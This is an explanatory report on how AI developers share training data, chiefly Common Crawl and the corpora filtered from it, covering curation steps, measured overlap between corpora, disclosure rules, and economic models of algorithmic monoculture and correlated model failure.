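# Shared training data among AI developers: effects on competition and safety

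## What shared training data is and how it reaches a model

Shared training data is any data that two or more AI developers use to train their models. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need trillions of words of text, and few collect all of it themselves. Many start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, or with a corpus (a collection of text prepared for training) that someone else has already filtered from that archive. Some buy text from the same vendors or train on the outputs of the same stronger model. Developers can share data in this sense without any agreement, for example by separately downloading the same files.

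A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to make these predictions from a huge corpus. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give an unusually full account of both in *Olmo 3*, because their employer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data and code for every stage. They pretrained their model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They followed this with "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, and then a shorter run on long documents. In post-training, the model imitated sample answers, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and practiced on problems for a reward.

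Curation means deciding what enters a corpus and in what proportion. A data recipe is a corpus together with the filtering, deduplication and mixing choices that produced it. Researchers also use "recipe" more loosely, as in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which applies it to the order of the training phases. Companies often guard their curation choices as trade secrets (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*), and even developers who release their models freely often withhold the training data. Most of what outsiders know about curation therefore comes from the minority of teams that publish.

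### From web page to corpus

Common Crawl is a US nonprofit that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 for researchers who could not afford to crawl the web themselves. Its *About* page lists a staff of about 18, an archive of more than 10 petabytes and one main funder, the Elbaz Family Foundation. Amazon hosts the files, and anyone can download them for free. Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month. The latest holds 2.16 billion pages from 34.3 million registered domains, or 371 tebibytes uncompressed, according to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About 830 million of its addresses were new to the archive. The October 2025 crawl was larger, at 2.61 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Blog*.

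Suppose a gardening site has a page on pruning apple trees. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, may not fetch it, because CCBot prioritizes addresses near the core of the web's network of links and obeys robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell crawlers what to skip. The archive is a sample of the web and generally holds only a random subset of a site's pages, even when the site allows crawling, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If CCBot fetches the pruning page, the archive stores its raw code, truncated at 5 mebibytes, along with a metadata file and a plain-text version.

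Everyone who uses the archive has the same page up to this point. Developers can then make different choices, starting with which crawls to use. Google built its corpus C4 from a single crawl in 2019, Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb from 96, and Ettinger and colleagues used 104.

**Extraction.** The developer next extracts clean text from the page's code, keeping the advice and dropping the menu. Common Crawl's own plain-text files retain a lot of menu text, so newer corpora use separate programs. DCLM-Baseline, the corpus introduced in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), uses resiliparse, FineWeb uses trafilatura, and the chipmaker NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC uses jusText. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran all three on the same crawl files and applied the same filters to each output. Of the pages that survived filtering with at least one program,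 61% survived with only one.

This difference is easy to miss because models trained on the three versions scored about the same on standard language tests. It shows up with tables, which jusText generally deletes. When the team added table-heavy pages to the training data, a model trained on resiliparse's text scored 11.9% on questions about Wikipedia tables, compared with 3.7% for trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText. The pruning dates could therefore reach one developer's model but not another's. *AICC* (2025) adds another option by replacing these programs' fixed rules with a model that parses the page.

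**Language and simple rules.** A classifier then guesses each page's language. FineWeb kept the pages that scored at least 0.65 for English, about 40% of the total, and *FineWeb2* (2025) later built a multilingual corpus from the other 60%. Cruder rules remove spam and broken text. One of C4's rules drops every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, such as a table row that reads "Bramley, late January". When Penedo and colleagues applied that rule alone, it removed around 30% of all tokens.

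**Deduplication.** Web pages are often copied, and a gardening portal may well have republished the pruning page with a new header. To catch near-copies, FineWeb computes 112 short numerical fingerprints from all the five-word sequences in a document and divides them into 14 groups of 8. It counts two documents as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints match in at least one group. If *s* is the proportion of five-word sequences that two documents share, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and about 5% when *s* is 0.5.

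Developers can use this method of removing duplicates and still get very different results. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls together, which left 4 trillion tokens. Removing them within each crawl separately left 20 trillion, and models trained on that version were better. In one crawl from 2013, removal across all crawls kept only a tenth of the text, and that tenth was worse than the rest, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Ettinger and colleagues instead removed duplicates across their whole collection, cutting it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and planned to repeat only the best pages later. They keep the most recent near-copy, while Penedo and colleagues keep one at random for FineWeb.

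**Quality.** The developer scores each remaining page with a classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. *DataComp-LM* provides a fairly well controlled test of how much this step matters, because its participants all filter the same raw pool of 240 trillion tokens and train models with fixed settings. Depending on the details of the quality classifier, a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranged from 35% to 44%.

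The pages a quality filter favors depend on who supplies its training examples. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, learned from ratings that Meta's Llama 3 model gave to sample pages. DCLM-Baseline favors more conversational text. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on each and found that those trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on school-style exams, while those trained on DCLM-Baseline did better on two tests of common sense. A forum thread on pruning would probably score higher with DCLM-Baseline's filter than with FineWeb-Edu's.

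**Mixing.** Finally, the developer combines the web text with other sources, such as code, books, encyclopedias and scientific papers, and decides how often to repeat each. In the final Olmo 3 pretraining mix, 76.1% of tokens come from Common Crawl pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Ettinger and colleagues found these proportions by training many tiny models on different mixes and using their scores to predict which mix would do best. This process gave much more weight to pages on science and software. When the team used tests that emphasized mathematics, coding or question answering, the procedure produced different mixes, so the choice of tests also shapes the corpus.

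Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents, of which about 3.15 billion, or one in eighty, contributed to the final mix. Separate teams often keep the same material, even with this much to discard and many ways to filter it. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measured the overlap between corpora that separate teams had filtered from Common Crawl, and found that the corpora FineWeb2 and HPLT 2.0 share 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish. The overlap varies widely. In Arabic, CulturaX shares 9.16 billion tokens with C4 but only 0.41 billion with ArabicWeb24.

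Developers also copy one another's choices. Ettinger and colleagues reused text that the DataComp-LM team had already extracted, followed most of its filtering rules and borrowed some of its examples of good writing. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reuses even more of others' work. About 80% of its 450 billion tokens are web text, mainly from DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. Its developers relied on those corpora's quality filters instead of filtering again, and they did not remove pages that appear in both. A small developer has good reason to do this because curation is expensive, but each shortcut removes a chance for its corpus to differ from everyone else's.

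### Forms of sharing

The arrangements differ in who can inspect the data, who can correct it, and who decides what goes in and who may use it.

| Form | Who controls entry | Who can inspect | Who can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open archive | The archive chooses pages, site owners can block its crawler, and anyone may download | Anyone | The archive, mostly for future crawls |
| Published derived corpus | The publisher chooses the text and sets the license | Anyone who accepts the license | The publisher in a new version, each user in its own copy |
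| Closed pool among members | The members, by contract | Members, as far as the contract allows | Members or a manager whom they appoint |
| Data trust | A trustee with a duty to the people who contributed the data | The trustee and those it admits | The trustee, often at a contributor's request |
| Common vendor | The vendor, through its sales | The vendor; each buyer sees what it bought | The vendor for later deliveries, each buyer in its own copy |
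| Distillation | The developer of the stronger model, through its terms of access | Whoever holds the outputs; the data behind them usually stays hidden | Each user can filter outputs, but only the stronger model's developer can fix the model |

An open archive is the easiest to inspect. Anyone can look up a web address in Common Crawl's index and see whether the archive holds it. Correcting it is harder, because Common Crawl treats its raw files as permanent once written, and a site owner who blocks CCBot today affects only later crawls. *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the publishers' association Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' articles and remove protected material from its datasets. Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it receives, so developers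 who use the archive can at least choose to drop those pages.

Developers who use a published derived corpus rely on its publisher's judgment about the raw pages. FineWeb comes with its code and a permissive license, and NVIDIA released Nemotron-CC under Common Crawl's terms of use, according to *Nemotron-H* (2025). Users can inspect such a corpus, but they may not do so closely. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that its developers accepted new datasets under an open license without asking how the publisher had obtained the text. They did read samples, and they rejected one Tamil corpus in which placeholders had replaced the numbers and English words. This kept the fault out of their own training data, but other users of the corpus would have to find it themselves or wait for the publisher to fix it. No correction reaches a model that has already trained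 on the faulty text unless its developer retrains it.

Closed pools and data trusts both restrict access, but the members of a closed pool write the rules for their own benefit, while a trustee owes a duty to the contributors and can in principle turn away a developer who would pay well but use the data badly. Sharing through common vendors is the hardest form to see from outside, because two rivals can buy the same text or human-written training examples without either knowing. Exclusive contracts keep data out of common use. Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who both work for groups that campaign for an open internet, argue in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026) that such contracts, together with publishers' defenses against crawlers, are already making online information less open.

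Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, passes on data indirectly. The midtraining mix for Olmo 3 includes written-out reasoning from Google's Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron models, together about 3.4% of its tokens. These passages are public, but they don't reveal what data those models were trained on. FineWeb-Edu passes on a model's influence less obviously, by selecting human-written web pages with a filter trained on Llama 3's ratings. Two developers who use FineWeb-Edu therefore both train on pages selected using those ratings, even if neither has trained on text that Llama 3 wrote.

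Sharing training data raises three questions. Does it make models behave alike, and in particular fail alike, so that one flaw appears in many products? Does it help new developers compete with established ones, or does pooling data expose participating firms to antitrust liability? And could a shared dataset, curated once, give many laboratories the benefit of safety filtering, the removal of material that is dangerous to train on?

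## Audits and disclosures: how much data developers have in common

### How many developers use Common Crawl

*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, covered 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of them (64%) were trained on a filtered version of the Common Crawl archive.

The true number could be higher, because some developers disclosed too little to tell. OpenAI gave no information about the training data for GPT-4, and Meta gave none for Llama 2. Baack took most of the models from two academic surveys, checked the paper for each, and left out image generators and adaptations of existing models. Each model counts once, however many people used it. The 64% is therefore good evidence of common practice among developers who publish, but it doesn't measure how much of the AI in daily use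 was trained on Common Crawl.

Developers used the Common Crawl archive partly because other developers did. BigScience, an international workshop that built an open language model in 2021 and 2022, added a filtered version of it because leaving it out might have undermined comparisons with earlier models. A developer who wants to show that a new training method works has the same reason to use data that earlier models were trained on.

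Since then, the data sources of the largest companies and the open developers seem to have diverged. In a second paper from 2024, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack noted that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and more recently OpenAI ran their own crawlers, while almost everyone else who disclosed their data appeared to use Common Crawl. Hall, who writes for Open Athena, which works on the open Marin models, describes much the same division in *There is no posttraining data commons* (2026). Hall says the big companies have "seemingly" switched to custom crawlers, but Marin and NVIDIA's Nemotron models still get most of their pretraining data from Common Crawl and other public collections. Hall's claim about the big companies is an outsider's guess, and a company with its own crawler might well keep using Common Crawl for old pages that are no longer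 online.

Even though OpenAI published GPT-3's data mix, writers give different figures for how much of the training data came from Common Crawl. Hall says about 60%, and Baack says more than 80%. Both are right, because the lower figure describes the text used in training and the higher one describes the collection it was drawn from. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists 410 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl text in a collection of 499 billion, or 82%. But OpenAI trained the model on only 300 billion tokens, of which about 180 billion, or 60%, came from Common Crawl. Training used less than half of the collection's Common Crawl text but repeated Wikipedia 3.4 times, so Wikipedia made up 3% of training despite being under 1% of the collection.

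The 60% figure is the better guide to what shaped GPT-3. The same distinction applies to any claim about shared data, because two developers can download identical files and then train on them in very different proportions. The proportions can also change during training. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which describes a small model for classifying and searching text, reports that FineWeb-Edu supplied 79% of the tokens in the first stage of training, 25% in the second and 6% in the third.

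### The main derived corpora

Most of the developers in Baack's sample used versions of Common Crawl that someone else had filtered and published, most often C4, from Google, and Pile-CC, the web portion of a larger collection, the Pile. Later teams have built many more filtered versions, and two surveys, *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) and *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), catalogue the earlier ones. The best-known corpora draw heavily on their predecessors.

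| Corpus | Developer and year | What the filters favor | What it takes from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google, 2019 | English pages in full sentences, without any word from a list of obscenities | A public, crowdsourced word list |
| Pile-CC | EleutherAI, 2020 | Pages that resemble those Reddit users linked to and upvoted | OpenWebText2, a collection of such pages |
| RefinedWeb | Technology Innovation Institute, 2023 | Pages that pass simple rules, after strict deduplication | Rules from Google DeepMind's MassiveText |
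| RedPajama-V2 | Together AI, 2023 | Very little; each page carries quality scores so that users can filter | Facebook's CCNet software and other teams' quality rules |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face, 2024 | Pages that pass rules chosen by training small test models | Rules from MassiveText and most of those from C4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | DataComp-LM team, 2024 | Pages that resemble chatbot answers and plain explanations on Reddit | RefinedWeb's rules |
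| Nemotron-CC | NVIDIA, 2024 | Pages that score well with any of several classifiers, plus rewritten pages | Quality classifiers from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu |
| Atlantic-CC | Liang, 2026 | Pages that a language model finds useful under written instructions | Common Crawl's raw pages, with a new method of filtering |

The early filters had side effects for everyone who used them. Baack notes that the word list behind C4 mainly targets pornography but also removed harmless pages from LGBTQ communities. Pile-CC relied on the taste of Reddit's users, a fairly uniform group. Models trained on C4 shared its gaps as well as its pages, and a count of shared pages does not measure those gaps.

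Newer corpora are mostly larger. RefinedWeb drew on crawls from 2008 to June 2023 and contained about 5 trillion tokens, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models*, though its developer released only part of it. RedPajama-V2 contains over 100 billion documents from 84 crawls. FineWeb has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

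Stricter filtering leaves less data to train on. Su, Kong and colleagues point out in *Nemotron-CC* that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu discard about 90% of their data, which leaves too little for a long training run such as Llama 3.1's, which used 15 trillion tokens. They combined several quality classifiers, relied less on simple rules and had a language model rephrase pages. The resulting corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion written by a model. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* reports that Nemotron-CC contains four times as many unique human-written tokens as DCLM. A developer who chooses Nemotron-CC over DCLM gets a different corpus, but DCLM's criteria for a good page still influence which pages are in it.

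Atlantic-CC is an exception to this pattern. To build it, Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, gave a language model the raw code of each web page and a written description of useful training data. The model either turned the page into clean text or discarded it, replacing both the extraction program and the quality filter. From the same pool of pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC. Models trained on the resulting text were also up to 12.9% better at predicting text.

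Running a large model on every web page would cost too much, so Liang trained a series of three small, fast models to imitate it. They made the same decision as the large model on 94.6% of pages and produced the 17.1 trillion tokens of Atlantic-CC. Because the code and models are public, other developers could write their own descriptions of useful text and get quite different corpora. They could also use Atlantic-CC itself, which is cheaper, and the history of C4 suggests that many would.

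Corpora built from the same archive, Common Crawl, differ in ways that software can detect. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* describes neural networks that identify whether a single passage came from C4, RefinedWeb, RedPajama-V2, FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline or another Common Crawl corpus. They did surprisingly well, and much better than a human. This is evidence against treating the corpora as interchangeable, but it reveals little about how many pages they share, because a network might distinguish two copies of the same page by how each team had cleaned the text.

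### Measuring the overlap

Comparing corpora page by page requires a list of the pages in each. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides web addresses for C4, RefinedWeb and the multilingual corpus CulturaX in a common format, along with counts of the domains in 96 unfiltered crawls. Hagar posted the address lists as *LLM-training-URLs* under the username nhagar. They have 365 million entries for C4, 968 million for the public part of RefinedWeb and 7.18 billion for CulturaX.

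A standard measure of overlap is the number of pages in both corpora divided by the number in either:

overlap = shared pages ÷ (pages in A + pages in B − shared pages)

Suppose that half of C4's pages, or 182.5 million, were also in RefinedWeb. The overlap would be 182.5 ÷ (365 + 968 − 182.5), or about 16%. Even if RefinedWeb contained every page in C4, the overlap would be only 365 ÷ 968, or 38%, because RefinedWeb is so much larger. For C4 and CulturaX, the maximum is 5%. The overlap can therefore be low even when one corpus contains all of another. When the sizes differ this much, the proportion of the smaller corpus that is also in the larger one is a more useful measure.

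Two corpora can overlap far more in websites than in pages. Suppose two teams start with the same pool and each keep a tenth of it, roughly as the makers of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu did, but choose their pages independently at random. Out of every 100 pages, on average 1 ends up in both corpora and 19 end up in at least one, so the page overlap is 1 ÷ 19, or about 5%. But the chance that a team keeps nothing from a website with 100 pages is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so nearly every website of that size would appear in both corpora.

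In practice, teams with similar ideas of quality pick many of the same pages, which raises the overlap in pages above what random filtering would produce, and some teams block whole websites, which lowers the overlap in domains. The example still shows why it matters whether overlap is counted by page or by domain. If someone plants false information on one page, the number of models at risk depends on how many developers kept that page. But a newspaper's political slant or a forum's slang can reach two models through entirely different pages of the same site.

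Baack explains that Common Crawl favors well-linked addresses, so the most prominent websites, such as Wikipedia, appear in every crawl. This increases the overlap in domains. Of the 2.17 billion pages in Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), 587.2 million had addresses the crawler had never visited before, and the other 73% were repeat visits. Developers who use different crawls will still find many of the same addresses in them, although the text at an address may have changed between visits.

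Addresses are an imperfect guide for that reason, and also because the same article can appear on several websites. Deduplication, which compares the text itself, has found very high overlap in languages with little text on the web. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) describes an attempt to pool every open source of Icelandic text. About 84% of the documents in the Icelandic part of FineWeb2 had a near-copy in another source, as did about two-thirds of those in three other web collections. When the team later considered adding CulturaX, it found that it already had 77% of that collection's Icelandic documents. Most of the text found in only one source came from a national corpus and a collection of PDFs. The team that built the Tamil model in *Agaram 2.5B* left out three collections because 61% to 79% of their text was already in its other crawls.

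English has far more text to choose from, and the best recent figure for English is lower. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin team combined 152 open datasets, many of them in English. Together they contained 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates across the whole collection cut 2.33 billion documents (12%) and 2.13 trillion tokens (8%).

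Those percentages seem low, given that Held also calls many of the datasets "largely duplicates" of one another. The most likely explanation is that a few huge datasets supply most of the tokens, so a small dataset can be almost entirely redundant without changing the total much. Duplicate removal also can't match a page with a version rewritten by a language model, and NVIDIA's datasets contain a lot of rewritten text. The 8% should therefore be read as a minimum for how much these datasets repeat each other.

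Held's account also shows that most of Marin's data comes from just four sources: the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a European project called HPLT. Any developer who wants trillions of openly available tokens will probably use the same four.

### Overlap after pretraining

Developers make more of their post-training data themselves. Hall argues that this stage has no equivalent of Common Crawl, because it now relies on tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly. Each task needs a working environment, a goal, tools and a way to grade the result. People put many documents on the web for their own reasons, but they rarely recorded their work in a form that a model can practice on.

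Software is the main exception, and even there most of the raw material is unusable. SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs, drew on about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 public projects. Only 11,407 came with both a description of the problem and a test of the solution, and 2,294 of those became working tasks. OpenAI later hired 93 programmers to check a sample of 1,699, and they flagged more than two-thirds for removal. A developer that needs many thousands of tasks has to build or buy them, sometimes from a vendor that also supplies its rivals.

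Hall's argument is weaker for the older methods of post-training, which use sample answers and ranked pairs. Public datasets of both kinds have circulated for years. UltraFeedback, for example, contains about 64,000 prompts with answers from various models and GPT-4's ratings of those answers. Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr, and the Allen Institute used it for Tülu 2, so both models were trained to favor the kinds of answers GPT-4 rated highly. In 2022 Anthropic released more than 160,000 human judgments about which of two answers was more helpful or less harmful, and researchers at many institutions have trained models on them. A dataset of a few tens of thousands of examples is tiny next to a pretraining corpus, but sharing it could matter more than its size suggests because it directly teaches a model how to answer and when to refuse.

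Post-training data also influences what goes into pretraining data. The quality classifier for DCLM-Baseline was trained partly on OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. GPT-4's style therefore influences which human-written pages get into DCLM-Baseline, much as Llama 3's ratings influence which pages get into FineWeb-Edu.

Text written by models has also spread across the web. When someone posts a ChatGPT answer on a forum and Common Crawl copies the forum, several developers may train on that answer without choosing to distill OpenAI's model, and perhaps without knowing the answer is there. To look for signs of this, Hugging Face's FineWeb team counted words and phrases that ChatGPT tends to overuse, such as "delve" and "as a large language model". These terms became noticeably more common in crawls after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The counts show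 a trend but don't measure the total amount of model-written text, since people also write "delve" and most model-written text contains none of these terms. A company that runs its own crawler would pick up the same kind of text, so it would still have this overlap with other developers.

### What closed developers disclose

The companies with the most capable models usually describe their training data only by category. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, for instance, lists public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and text that Anthropic generated itself, but gives no amounts. NVIDIA observed that little was known about the makeup of the training data even for Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. Occasionally the people who publish datasets disclose who uses them. *Common Corpus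 (2025)*, which describes a large openly licensed collection, named Anthropic as one of the collection's users.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The rule took effect in August 2025 for new models, while developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

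Under the template, developers name the large public datasets they used. They also name their crawlers, say when the crawlers ran, and list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer. Developers must also say whether they used licensed data, data from users or model-written text, and explain how they dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

The lists of datasets and domains are the useful part of the summaries for measuring overlap. If two companies both named FineWeb, outsiders would at least know that they had a corpus in common. But the summaries do not include individual pages, the developer's filters, or how often the developer sampled each source during training. In the GPT-3 figures, accounting for sampling frequency alone changes 82% to 60%. Developers report total size only as a broad range, and the highest range for text covers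 everything above 10 trillion tokens. They can generally describe private datasets without naming them, so two companies could buy the same text from the same vendor and outsiders could not tell from the summaries.

Hugging Face published a summary for its SmolLM3 model, and the Swiss AI Initiative published one for Apertus. Both had already described their training data in much more detail elsewhere, so the summaries added little. The rule will make more difference where a company has disclosed almost nothing, but even there a list of domains would probably make two corpora look more alike than they are, because even two random samples of the web contain most of the same large sites.

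The exact overlap between the training data of frontier models is unknown. To calculate it, someone would need lists of the pages that at least two developers trained on, and a record of how often each developer trained on each page. The figures for open corpora can't be used as an estimate, because closed developers' crawlers may follow different rules from Common Crawl's, and some of their data comes from contracts and users that no open developer has. Closed developers probably all train on Wikipedia, popular public code and the most prominent websites, but how much else they share is guesswork.

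## Formal models: when sharing causes joint failure and when rivals choose to share

Even an exact measure of the overlap in training data would not show how much the overlap matters. Developers who train on the same pages can get models that make different mistakes, and models can also share mistakes without having shared any pages. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of when a shared input makes separate systems fail together, and of when competing firms choose to share data. The results depend on assumptions, some of which fit AI developers badly.

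### How a common cause multiplies joint failure

Suppose three AI models each fail on 10% of requests. If their failures are independent, all three fail on the same request 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. A user who gets a bad answer from one model can almost always get a good one from one of the other two.

Now suppose that half of each model's failures come from a common cause, such as a false claim in a corpus that all three developers used. All three models then fail together on 5% of requests because of that cause. Their remaining failures are independent and coincide on about 0.01% of requests. The joint failure rate is therefore about 5%, fifty times as high as before.

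The joint-failure ratio expresses this comparison:

joint-failure ratio = observed rate at which all the models fail ÷ product of their separate failure rates

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses a ratio to measure how often separate systems fail the same people. A ratio of 1 is expected if the systems fail independently, and a ratio above 1 indicates correlated failure.

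The common cause makes no difference to someone who uses only one model, since each model still fails 10% of the time. It also increases the proportion of requests on which all three models succeed, from 73% to 81%. It harms people who rely on one model to catch another's mistakes, or who need at least one of the three to work.

The ratio depends heavily on how accurate the models are. If each model failed on only 1% of requests and a common cause still produced half of those failures, all three would fail together on about 0.5% of requests. That is a tenth of the earlier rate, but the ratio would be about 5,000 instead of 50. A comparison of two groups of models should therefore include the joint failure rate as well as the ratio.

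A high ratio also doesn't prove that shared data caused the joint failures, because some requests may be harder for every model. Suppose half of all requests are easy and no model fails on them, while each of the three models fails independently on 20% of the hard ones. Each model then fails on 10% of all requests. If failures were independent across all requests, the three would fail together on 0.1% of them. They actually fail together on 0.4%, so the ratio is 4 even without shared data.

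### When every firm uses the same algorithm

Most of the theory concerns monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems built from the same parts. The standard example is hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens and the shared system is more accurate than the alternatives.

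In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The human evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

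Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever the other does, although both firms would hire better people if neither used it. The theorem requires that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also requires that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

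A small example shows how this can happen. Take three candidates worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and use the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose a human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
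|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.638 | 0.618 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 0.618, compared with 0.621 if neither had adopted it. The loss comes from the firm that hires second, which has to take the algorithm's second choice if it uses the same ranking as the first firm. A separate evaluator would reassess the candidates and might notice a strong one whom the algorithm had underrated.

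The loss in this example is under 1%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example, with different assumptions about values and errors, in which it is about 4%. The paradox disappears if the algorithm is much better than the humans, because its accuracy then outweighs the lack of a second opinion. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of rankings, sharing an algorithm does no harm. With 15 candidates and one pattern of errors, the second firm did better by using the same ranking as the first.

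*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extended the analysis to many firms and many applicants. Firms can only estimate each applicant's true value. They all share one estimate under monoculture, while each makes its own independent estimate under "polyculture". There are fewer jobs than applicants, and applicants differ at random in which firms they like best. Each firm makes an offer to every applicant whose estimated value is above a cutoff, and applicants accept their favorite offer.

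Under monoculture, a single estimate determines whether an applicant gets a job, whereas under polyculture an applicant gets a job if the highest of many estimates is above the cutoff. Peng and Garg's first theorem is that as the number of firms grows, this highest estimate predicts an applicant's value almost perfectly. Together the firms hire nearly all the best applicants and almost nobody else, even though each firm judges applicants badly on its own. Firms that share one algorithm never get this benefit, however many there are.

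The difference can be large. Suppose 25 firms have jobs for half the applicants, applicants' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and estimates of those values can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction. Under monoculture, an applicant at the 60th percentile has a 60% chance of a job and one at the 40th percentile has a 40% chance. Under polyculture, their chances are about 98% and zero.

The second theorem is more favorable to monoculture. An applicant whose shared estimate is high enough gets an offer from every firm and can take their favorite, so applicants who find jobs get ones they like better. Monoculture doesn't leave more people without work, because the number of jobs is fixed, but it changes who goes without and shuts out some strong applicants whom independent firms would have hired. A third theorem shows that people who can apply to more firms benefit from doing so under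 polyculture, because each application is another chance at a high estimate, but not under monoculture.

Firms benefit in the first theorem only if very large errors are very rare. If they are more common, the highest of many estimates may just reflect one firm's extreme overestimate. Peng and Garg later found that, in that case, independent firms can hire nearly at random.

Peng and Garg also tested the theory by training 45 simple models on census data to predict whether a person's income was above a threshold. Each model used a different pair of the ten available features. They then simulated markets in which five firms ranked applicants with these models. In 47 of 50 trials on the Texas data, the firms together selected better applicants when each used a different model than when all used the same one, whichever of the five it was. On the California data, this happened in only 19 of 50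 trials, although the mix of models beat the average of the five single-model markets in 44.

This experiment is closer to the situation of AI developers than the theorems are. The Texas models all learned from the same dataset, yet they differed enough for the firms to benefit from variety. They differed because they used different features, which is a much bigger difference than two developers would get by training the same kind of model on the same text.

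Later work has made monoculture look less alarming, at least in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk in that setting. Raghavan has also become less worried about it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and Hedden argue that several common objections to monoculture fail and the others are not decisive. For example, they doubt that monoculture makes a person more likely to be rejected by every employer.

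### Sharing data without sharing a model

Several assumptions in the hiring models fail when firms share training data but build their own AI models. One is that everyone who uses the algorithm gets exactly the same output. Two developers who start from the same archive still make their own choices, so their models will disagree at least sometimes. Another is that firms that stop sharing will make independent errors, but their separate crawlers still visit many of the same large sites.

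Jobs are also scarce, but a chatbot can give one person a correct answer without taking it from anyone else. Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox depends on the first firm hiring a candidate whom the second firm then cannot hire, so it has no direct equivalent for chatbots. However, the reassuring part of Peng and Garg's analysis doesn't carry over either. A fixed number of jobs keeps the number of unsuccessful applicants constant, whereas nothing fixes the number of questions that every chatbot gets wrong, and in the three-model example that number rose fiftyfold.

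The hiring models also leave out how the rest of the market reacts. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a freight market in which AI agents choose carriers while prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. The agents agreed as much as the simpler theory predicts on the first day, but whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether several firms that share one dataset can learn rules that rarely all fail on the same case, as they could if each had its own dataset. Each firm in their model needs an accurate rule for answering yes-or-no questions.

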